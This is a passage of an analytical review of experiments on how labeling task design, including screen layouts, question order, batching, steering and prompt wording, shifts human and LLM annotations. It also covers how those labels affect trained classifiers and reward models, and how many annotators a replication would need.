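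The grid-world experiments can't settle this dispute, because the researchers assigned everyone the same values by teaching them the points. Steering could make choices more accurate by that standard, but participants' own values weren't involved, so it couldn't override them. A better test would let people answer according to their own values, train one system on steered answers and another on answers to a neutral question, and then ask new people which system behaves better.

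Dandekar and colleagues offer a useful test of whether the information shown to annotators manipulates them. Showing a representative sample of the agent's behavior corrects annotators' beliefs, while hiding its failures is manipulation. By this test, a developer could not justify showing only the crash video or only the safe one unless the agent usually drove that way.

No such test exists for steering through a rule, where there may be no correct answer. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people often form preferences while answering, even a neutral question partly shapes their answers, so some influence is unavoidable. Developers can still publish the rule, ask annotators whether they agree with it, and keep a control group that answers a neutral question. Steering is easiest to defend when annotators accept the rule and the algorithm uses the same one. Otherwise, the labels may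 be more consistent but less informative about what people want.

### From driving to text

These rules make little difference when annotators compare two single chatbot answers. If nothing follows the answer, no later reward is possible, so partial return and regret rank the two answers the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for language models that work through longer tasks.

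The difference returns in longer conversations. Suppose a user asks for help with a job application, and one reply is a generic letter while another asks which job the letter is for. Annotators asked "Which reply has better immediate outcomes?" would choose the letter, but if asked "Which reply reflects better decision-making?" they may choose the reply that asks about the job. Annotators' beliefs about the agent could also affect their labels. For example, they may want a coding agent to delete unused files without asking if they trust it, but not if they have seen it delete the wrong files.

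Neither the grid-world study nor the driving study tested such judgments, and both had advantages that text lacks. The delivery game had a known score, and most people already understand the trade-off between speed and safety on the road. A tactful reply has no agreed score, so developers can't display one or easily teach annotators to calculate it. Rewording the question is the easiest of the three interventions to apply to text, but it had the weakest effects in the game. Those effects could be larger for text, where annotators haven't been taught a score and may be forming their opinion as they read the question.

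## The same test applied to language models that label

Developers now often use LLMs instead of people to label data. Reiter and colleagues tested how sensitive these models are to task design, using the 3,000 tweets from the five-layout experiment.

They used seven models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, and two from the French company Mistral. The definitions stayed the same throughout, but three features of the task varied, which made 12 designs:

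- The model answered the questions about offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or in one request with either question first.
- It saw one tweet at a time, or a fixed batch of six.
- It gave labels alone, or added a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

Every model labeled every tweet three times in each design.

### Repeating a design and changing it

An LLM annotator can label the same tweet differently in two identical runs because its output is partly random. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) separates this variation between runs from the variation caused by rewording the prompt. Reiter and colleagues make the same distinction for whole task designs.

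When they repeated a design, the median Fleiss' kappa between the three runs was 0.91. To measure the effect of changing the design, they took each tweet's most common label in each design and compared pairs of designs for the same model, which gave a median Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Most of this drop can be attributed to the design because the repeated runs provide a baseline, which the human experiment lacked. The drop may be understated, since the most common of three labels varies less than a single label.

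| Model | Same design repeated | Design changed | Compared with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

These are averages for each model. Llama 4's labels were the most consistent when the same prompt was rerun, but they were no more stable across designs than Mistral Medium 3.5's. A developer who reruns one prompt and gets the same labels therefore can't assume that another reasonable prompt would produce them too.

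### Batching, joint questions and confidence requests

The table shows how each change affected the label share, in percentage points, with the range across the seven models in brackets.

| Change | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Six tweets at once instead of one | −5.9 (−20.0 to +0.3) | +1.8 (−4.2 to +11.0) |
| Joint request, offensive language first, instead of separate requests | +2.7 (−0.1 to +6.8) | +2.3 (−5.5 to +11.7) |
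| Joint request, hate speech first, instead of separate requests | +1.1 (−2.2 to +5.0) | −0.7 (−8.8 to +3.8) |
| Confidence score requested | +2.3 (−0.3 to +4.6) | −1.0 (−12.3 to +2.7) |

Every range includes both increases and decreases. Batching, which cuts costs by about 76%, raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Asking both questions together, with the offensive language question first, raised that share by 11.7 points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini.

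The averages are a poor guide to what another model would do. All eight are significant if the effects are assumed to be the same for every model, but when Reiter and colleagues let the effects differ between models, only the effect of confidence requests on offensive language labels remained significant.

Llama 3.1 8B, the least reliable of the seven, also strongly influences the averages. Without it, the effect of batching on offensive language labels shrinks from −5.9 to −3.5 points, and the effect of confidence requests on hate speech labels changes from −1.0 to +0.9. At the other extreme, no single change shifted GPT-5.4's labels by more than 3.6 points on average.

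### Are LLM annotators more sensitive than people?

Reiter and colleagues conclude that task design affects LLM annotators more than people. They compare the standard deviation of the label share across designs, excluding designs that request confidence scores because nobody asked people for them. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from each model's published effects. It covers only the choice between separate and joint requests and the order of the questions.

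| Designs compared | Offensive language (points) | Hate speech (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People, five layouts | 3.31 | 2.70 |
| LLM annotators, all 12 designs | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| LLM annotators, six designs without confidence requests | 4.63 | 5.13 |
| LLM annotators, arrangement of the questions only | 2.1 | 3.8 |

Across the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, the spread for LLM annotators is 1.4 times the spread for people on offensive language and 1.9 times on hate speech. But three of those designs showed six tweets at once, and none of the human layouts did. When only the arrangement of the questions varies, LLM annotators seem less sensitive than people for offensive language and more sensitive for hate speech. The rough figures for this comparison may be somewhat low because they average over batching and confidence requests, which could hide effects found only in some designs.

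Five layouts are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution of possible layouts, the 95% confidence intervals for the human figures would run from 2.0 to 9.5 points for offensive language and from 1.6 to 7.8 for hate speech. The LLM figures of 4.63 and 5.13 fall well inside these intervals. Task design clearly affects both kinds of annotator, but this comparison can't show which is more sensitive.

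Reiter and colleagues also report that asking both questions together lowered the share of offensive language labels by 6.0 points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among LLM annotators. However, the 2.7-point rise comes from the design with offensive language first, whereas the human screen listed hate speech first. In the matching LLM design, the share rose by 1.1 points, though it fell for two of the seven models.

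The response format differed too. People could tick one box and move on, but the models had to give a label for each question. Showing people two yes/no questions on one screen would test whether the format explains the difference. In any case, Reiter and colleagues are right that a pilot with people can't replace testing the model that will do the labeling.

### What the large design effects include

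Reiter and colleagues use the term instrument uncertainty for the variation that comes from the researcher's choice of model and task design. They measure it with design effects, adding one source of variation at a time.

| Sources included | Offensive language: 95% margin (points) | Offensive language: design effect | Hate speech: 95% margin (points) | Hate speech: design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
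| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | 1.0 | ±1.7 | 1.0 |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 | 1.2 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 | 57.7 | ±11.4 | 45.5 |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 | 76.7 | ±17.7 | 110.6 |

The headline figures of 76.7 and 110.6 include the choice of model, so they don't measure the effect of task design alone. Switching models is more like hiring different annotators than changing the labeling screen. For hate speech, the choice of model accounts for more than half of the total. On average, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

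Reiter and colleagues compare these figures with human design effects of 13 to 15, but the human figures include nothing equivalent to model choice, because all the annotators came from the same pool. Without model choice and confidence requests, the LLM design effects are about 39 for offensive language and 37 for hate speech, calculated from the published standard deviations.

A design effect of this kind also depends on the number of tweets. If task design shifts the label share with a standard deviation of σ, and p is the average share across n tweets, then

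design effect ≈ 1 + nσ² / (p(1 − p))

Labeling more tweets reduces the sampling error but leaves σ unchanged, so the ratio grows. A spread that gives a design effect of 57.7 with 3,000 tweets would give about 7 with 300 and about 570 with 30,000. The spread in percentage points is therefore easier to compare across studies.

### Can a confidence score replace a second design?

Reiter and colleagues measured the average gap between the models' stated confidence and actual agreement. For offensive language, the gap was 5.0 points for agreement with another design, 7.4 for another run of the same design and 21.8 for an individual person. Confidence therefore matched stability across designs better than it matched repeatability, probably because the models' stated confidence was lower than the rate at which they repeated their labels. These results are more favorable to confidence scores than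 the researchers' own argument, which is that the scores can't show whether a label would change under a different design.

Low confidence also helped to identify tweets whose label changed between designs. The AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across models and questions, and was 0.93 for GPT-5.4 on both questions. A developer could use the confidence scores to choose tweets for human review, but the scores don't show whether another design would raise or lower the label share. Asking a model for confidence scores also changes its labels, and the scores depend on the design. Batching lowered average confidence in the offensive language labels by 6.6 points.

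### Changes in wording

The 12 designs all used the same basic wording. Li and colleagues varied the wording for five open models on four tasks: rating offensiveness, rating politeness, detecting irony and classifying emotions. New answer options had the largest effect, but reordering, misspelling or capitalizing the options also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger models, was the most stable.

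The preprint concludes that typos and reversed options affect people less than they affect LLM annotators. The average divergence from the base prompt was lower for LLM annotators (0.22) than for people (0.33), but the small human samples inflate the figure for people.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased toward it. Li and colleagues chose which edits to show people partly by how strongly they had affected the models. Such edits will tend to affect models more than people, even if both are equally sensitive to edits in general. A fairer test would choose the edits at random and draw ten answers per text from each model instead of 100.

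Rewording a prompt can have large effects even when the meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found substantial disagreement between equivalent prompts. It warns that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since some inaccurate prompts agreed with others on up to 71% of labels.

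*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 tasks to see how often their labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. The choice of prompt contributed less than 1% of the explained variance in that risk. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because a factor that explains little of the variance can still cause a large shift. In Reiter and colleagues' data, task design explains only 0.7% of the variance in offensive language labels, because most of the variance comes from the tweets, yet batching alone moved the share of tweets labeled offensive by 5.9 points.

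People and LLMs seem to have difficulty labeling the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for 14 political science tasks. The models disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the coders, and clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement within both groups. The coders were the researchers themselves, so ordinary annotators may not match the models as closely.

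### Training on the labels

Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on their labels. Other researchers have trained models on LLM labels, but they have rarely varied the task design. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) measured how a single prompt revision affected the labels, but not how it affected models trained on them. Accuracy usually improved slightly, but recall (the share of true cases that the annotator finds) fell more often than it rose.

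The closest test is an older experiment on preference labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, choose the better of two summaries. They compared a prompt with only that basic question to one that defined qualities such as accuracy and coverage and required an explanation before the choice. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a summarizer.

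| Measure | Simple prompt (%) | Detailed prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched human preferences | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Reward model accuracy on human preferences | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| Human raters who preferred the resulting summarizer | 41 | 59 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 45 | 55 |

The detailed prompt produced better labels and a better summarizer, but a less accurate reward model. A developer who had checked only the reward models would have picked the prompt that led to the worse summarizer. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared one summarizer per prompt, and their significance test doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. The detailed prompt also added both definitions and an explanation, so either could have caused the differences.

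Position affected the labels, so Lee and colleagues showed the models each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the results. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after the swap in 18% of pairs, and in those pairs it nearly always chose the first summary shown. The smallest version of PaLM 2 did so in 56% of pairs and nearly always chose the second. As with batching, the direction of the effect depended on the model.

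Errors in LLM labels can carry over to a classifier trained on them. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Accuracy was 91.1% with the dataset's original labels and 83.9% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not compare task designs, but one of their remedies was to vary the examples in the prompt and use a human label wherever the model's label changed, which raised accuracy to 89.2%. Replacing the labels whose probabilities were least certain gave 81.6%. Changing the prompt may therefore reveal bad labels better than the model's uncertainty does, although the two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels.

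Reiter and colleagues have published their labels, so anyone could train a separate classifier on the labels from each of the 12 designs. Under the δ² formula used earlier for the human layouts, a 5.9-point shift would lower accuracy by about a third of a point, while the 20-point shift that batching caused in Llama 3.1 8B would lower it by 4 points.

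## How large the effects are and how far they have been replicated

The table compares the main results of the labeling experiments. "Not tested" means the researchers did not train a model on the labels. A dash in the last column means a public release of the data is unconfirmed.

| Study | What changed | Sample | Change in labels | Change in the model | Annotators randomized? | Data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
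| *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* | One screen, or two with skips | 1,007 people, 20 tweets | Up to 7.3 points (hate speech) and 6.2 (offensive language) | Not tested | Apparently | – |
| Kern and colleagues | Five screen layouts | 917 people, 3,000 tweets | Up to 6.7 points (hate speech) and 7.4 (offensive language) | Balanced accuracy differs by up to 2.3 and 3.0 points | Yes | Yes |
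| Beck and colleagues | Position of a tweet in its batch | 908 people and the tweets from the row above | −2.8 and −4.5 points from first tweet to fiftieth | Not tested | No, one fixed order per batch | Yes |
| Röttger and colleagues | Personal opinion or detailed guidelines | 40 people, 200 tweets | Kappa rises from 0.20 to 0.78 | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Wessel and colleagues | Target of a definition | 354 people, 300 articles | Up to 0.8 points on a six-point scale | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
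| Balagopalan and colleagues | Describing features or judging violations | 3,373 people, 8,000 images and comments | Feature labels imply more violations, by under 8 to 20 points | Less accurate in all four settings | Not properly | – |
| *Bias in the Loop* | Typing a correction after rejecting a suggestion | 2,784 people, 10 tables | About 5 points more wrong suggestions accepted, 7 points fewer right ones rejected | Not tested | Yes | – |
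| Bansal and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons | 26 people, 500 pairs | Opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs | 6.6-point swing in win rates, using LLM labels | Separate groups | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons | 6,766 pairs after filtering | Correlation of 0.90 between formats | 0.3 points on RewardBench, 7.8 on AlpacaEval | Same people gave both | Yes |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Lessons in judging by partial return | 20 people | Choices fit the rule 21.8 points more often | Near-optimal driving less often | Yes, then exclusions | – |
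| Lee and colleagues | Simple or detailed prompt | One LLM annotator | Match with human preferences rises 1.9 points | Reward model 3.7 points less accurate, but a better summarizer | Does not apply | – |
| Reiter and colleagues | Twelve task designs | Seven LLM annotators, 3,000 tweets | Batching: −5.9 points (offensive language), +1.8 (hate speech) | Not tested | Every model did every design | Yes |

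In the first row, "apparently" marks random assignment as an inference from the 2022 chapter's appendix, which compares the demographics of the six conditions, as researchers usually do after random assignment. The standard errors for item order in the third row are too small, as explained earlier. The table omits Li and colleagues' edited prompts because the divergences reported for them can't be converted into changes in label share.

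Six of the twelve studies trained a model. Only two, by Kern and colleagues and by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, randomly assigned people to different versions of the labeling task and then trained models on their answers. The Hatgis-Kessell study had about ten people in each training group after exclusions. So the evidence that task design changes labels and, through them, the trained model comes mostly from Kern and colleagues' experiment, which used tweets and BERT.

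### Effects on a common scale

Differences in log-odds put the labeling experiments on the same scale as the classic survey experiments, even though the shares start at different levels.

| What changed | Lower share (%) | Higher share (%) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "the freedom" to a survey question, 1974 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 0.28 |
| Screen layout, hate speech, 2022 | 39.3 | 46.6 | 0.30 |
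| Screen layout, offensive language, 2023 | 51.6 | 59.0 | 0.30 |
| Screen layout, hate speech, 2023 | 26.8 | 33.5 | 0.32 |
| Order of two survey questions on abortion | 48.1 | 60.7 | 0.51 |
| More or less hateful tweets shown first, 2022 | 33 | 51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 or GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, hate speech | 18.6 | 39.8 | 1.06 |
| Order of two survey questions on reporters, 1948 | 37 | 73 | 1.53 |

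Screen layout had about as much effect as adding two words to a survey question. The layout figures overstate the typical difference between versions, because each is the gap between the highest and lowest of three or five versions. In the 2022 experiment, what annotators had just read had more than twice as much effect as layout, although that result comes from preliminary slides and a subset of 20 tweets. This result deserves replication more than any of the layout results.

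### Three kinds of repetition

A direct replication uses the original instrument and items with new people. If the result recurs, it is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different instrument, different items or a different kind of annotator. It gives better evidence of how general an effect is, but when it fails, it is unclear whether the original result was wrong or the change of design made the difference. A reanalysis applies new calculations to the old data, which can expose a mistake but can't rule out an unusual sample.

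| Finding | Later evidence | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout changes labels (2022) | Five layouts, same team | Conceptual | Layout mattered again, but offensive language moved the other way |
| A single screen lowers the offensive language share (2023) | Reiter and colleagues' analysis of the human labels | Reanalysis | Same result |
| Layout changes labels (2023) | Reiter and colleagues' LLM labels | Conceptual, overlapping team | Design mattered, in directions that varied by model |
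| A short definition does not raise agreement (Ross and colleagues, 2017) | Röttger and colleagues' short definition | Conceptual, another team | Same result |
| Feature labels imply more violations | Four settings within one study | Conceptual, same team | Same direction in all four |
| Lessons bring choices closer to a rule | A second game, same team | Conceptual | Held for partial return, not for regret |
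| Ratings and comparisons often conflict | Wang and colleagues' preference data | Conceptual, another team | Far less conflict when the same people gave both |

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the five-layout experiment, for either its labels or its classifiers, or of any other experiment in the main table. Survey research has many more replications, including 36 of the forbid/allow experiment.

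The reanalysis in the second row is a useful check on the arithmetic. Reiter and colleagues found a 5.98-point drop for the single screen, close to the 6.1-point difference in the published shares, which average 57.7% for the four other layouts and 51.6% for the single screen. But both calculations use the same 44,900 labels, so their agreement isn't evidence that new annotators would behave the same way. The order study also used these labels, but for a new question.

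Two of the experiments described earlier were preregistered: Wessel and colleagues' on definitions and Schroeder and colleagues' on suggested labels. Neither was designed to repeat the layout experiments.

Most null results appear in papers whose main findings are positive. Examples are the results for the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* and for matching the training and test layouts in Kern and colleagues' study. The clearest null results from retrained models concern who does the labeling. According to Beck's 2023 review, Binns and colleagues trained one toxicity model on men's labels and another on women's, and the two were very similar. There seems to be no equivalent paper in which researchers varied the task's design, retrained the models and reported no change. That absence is only weak evidence that task design affects models, because researchers are less likely to write up null results.

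Poor documentation may also discourage replication. Kern and colleagues suggest it is one reason researchers had trouble recreating CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled images. Their paper includes the whole tutorial, so a direct replication would be fairly easy to set up.

### One team and one set of tweets

Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter co-wrote five of the twelve studies in the main table: both layout experiments, the item order study, *Bias in the Loop* and the LLM study. All four researchers on the 2022 experiment were among the six on the 2023 one. The team has been open about the limits of its work and has released its main dataset, but a practice shared by all its studies, such as recruiting Americans through Prolific, could affect every result in the same way.

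The tweets also come mostly from one source. Four of those five studies used the Davidson corpus of about 25,000 English-language tweets, as did Röttger and colleagues, who are otherwise independent. Röttger and colleagues and Kern and colleagues both favored tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown layout effects in images or video, or outside the United States. The best evidence from elsewhere is a study of mostly images by a separate team, Balagopalan and colleagues, but it changed what annotators had to decide, not just the layout.

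Other groups have begun to run their own experiments. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang, in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, compared six interfaces for labeling vaccine misinformation. Kwon, Clark and colleagues, in *Labeling in Their Shoes*, studied empathy priming as a way to improve labels of sexist content and found that crowdworkers differed systematically from experts even with many annotators. van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, ran an experiment on annotation bias at a time of polarized opinion about facts. These studies widen the range of tasks, but none repeats the five-layout experiment.

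*Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) reports two experiments with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans, who judged whether statements were arguments and then reported what they believed other people would judge. The parties consistently differed less in these beliefs than in their own judgments. Earlier work by Jakobsen and colleagues found, according to Beck's dissertation, that liberals and conservatives labeled arguments about cloning and the minimum wage differently, and that the difference carried over into models. Whether asking for beliefs would also produce less biased models is untested. Participants reported their beliefs after their judgments, so question order might explain part of the smaller gap. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the labels are better, since both parties could share the same mistaken idea of what others think.

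### Why the 2022 and 2023 layouts disagree

The clearest conflict in this literature is between the team's two layout experiments. In 2022, moving from one screen to two lowered the share of offensive language labels from 40.0% to 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order. In 2023, the same change raised the share from 51.6% to about 58.7%. The order study describes the 2022 result as changes of "five to seven percentage points" without saying whether the share rose or fell, so a reader of that paper would not notice the conflict.

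The answer options are the most likely cause. In 2022, every version gave each tweet a single category, so "offensive language" meant offensive but not hateful. In 2023, annotators could apply both labels, so the share included hateful tweets that were also offensive. Kern and colleagues explain in a footnote that they made the change because they found it too restrictive and difficult for annotators to treat the categories as mutually exclusive, as the corpus's original labelers had to.

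In the 2022 results, the offensive language share fell by 4.6 points and the hate speech share rose by 5.3 when the hate speech question came first. The total share of tweets with either label hardly changed, from 81.3% to 82.0%. The offensive language share fell because more tweets got a "yes" to the first question, and annotators were not asked the second question about those tweets.

The version with offensive language first fits this account less well, because more tweets ended up with neither label. It is still plausible that annotators withheld labels to avoid the follow-up question.

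An invented example shows how the same opinions can produce opposite results. Suppose annotators consider 30 of 100 tweets hateful and offensive, 30 merely offensive and 40 harmless. When the two labels are on separate screens, they also say "yes" to hate speech for 5 of the merely offensive tweets. When both labels are on a single screen, they tick only "hate speech" for half of the hateful tweets.

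| Answer options | Offensive language, one screen | Offensive language, two screens |
|---|---|---|
| One category per tweet (2022) | 30 | 25 |
| Both labels allowed (2023) | 45 | 60 |

Splitting the questions lowers the share by 5 points in the first row and raises it by 15 in the second, although no one's opinion about which tweets are offensive has changed.

The original labels offer a rough check on real tweets. Kern and colleagues report how many of the three original labelers put each of their 3,000 tweets in each category. Of those labels, 25.9% were hate speech and 41.7% were offensive language. On the 2023 single screen, where labelers could apply both labels, the same tweets got 26.8% and 51.6%. The offensive language share rose by about 10 points and the hate speech share barely changed, as one would expect if the main difference was that labelers could apply both. But different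 people gave the two sets of labels, years apart. The researchers had also chosen the tweets by their original labels, so new labels would have moved toward the corpus average even with the same options.

Other differences seem less important. The annotators came from the same country and platform, and the "don't know" button was equally common in all three 2022 versions. The 20 tweets used in 2022 are a bigger worry, because the effect of splitting the screen may vary between tweets. But an unlucky choice of 20 tweets could explain the whole gap between −4.6 and +7.2 points only if the effect had a standard deviation of about 27 points across tweets, which seems too large for a change of layout.

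The public *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2* data record both answers for every tweet and annotator, so anyone can test the explanation by counting a tweet as offensive only if the same annotator did not also call it hateful, and then comparing the layouts again. If the rise on two screens disappears or becomes a fall, the answer options explain most of the conflict. The published shares are not enough for this test because they don't show how often people applied both labels. In Condition A, the share that was offensive but not hateful could be anywhere from 24.8% to 51.6%.

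A new experiment could settle the matter by independently varying whether annotators may choose only one category or both, and whether the task uses one screen or two. If the conflict is about 12 points, as it appears to be, about 60 annotators in each of the four groups would be enough under the cautious assumptions explained next.

### How many annotators a replication needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a change of 3 points in a label share of about 30%, using the usual 5% significance level. She wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the change is real. With independent labels, each condition needs

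n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the label share and δ the change. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Here that is 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0009, or about 3,660 labels.

Clustering by annotator raises the number of labels each condition needs. With 50 labels per annotator and an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each condition then needs about 21,600 labels from about 430 annotators.

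Giving both conditions the same items lowers the number, because differences between items cancel out. If ω is the share of the variance that lies between items, the design effect becomes

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC − ω

The table gives the number of annotators per condition, assuming 50 labels each and an ω of 0.3. In the middle column, the two conditions use different tweets and each tweet gets three labels, so the labels are also clustered by tweet.

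| ICC for annotators | New tweet for every label | Different tweets, three labels each | Same tweets in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 181 | 225 | 159 |
| 0.05 | 253 | 297 | 231 |
| 0.10 | 432 | 476 | 410 |
| 0.20 | 791 | 835 | 769 |

Sharing the tweets helps, but differences between annotators matter far more, and collecting more labels from each person doesn't remove them. At an ICC of 0.1, the researcher would need about 366 people in each condition even with unlimited labels per person.

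Kern and colleagues had about 183 annotators per condition. That is enough to reliably detect a 3-point change if the ICC is 0.03, as Eckman and colleagues estimated from the 2022 data, but only a change of about 4.5 points or more if it is 0.1. The printed t-value for the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between Conditions B and C is doubtful, and detecting a gap that small would take about 730 annotators per condition even at an ICC of 0.03. Replicating the largest layout effect, the 7.2-point rise in offensive language labels from one screen to two, would take only about 83 per condition at an ICC of 0.1. But the most striking published effects tend to be overestimates, so a careful replicator would plan for an effect half that size and recruit about 330 per condition.

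Each annotator could also label half of their tweets under each version, with the order of the versions randomized. If the change affects everyone equally, differences between annotators also cancel out, and about 88 annotators could be enough instead of 820. But the first version may influence how people use the second. For example, someone who has just answered 25 separate questions about offensive language may keep asking themselves that question when both labels share a screen.

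These numbers apply to the labels. A replication of the classifiers should also include the baseline that the original lacked. Two independent groups per layout, each as large as the original group, would require about 1,830 annotators across the five layouts.
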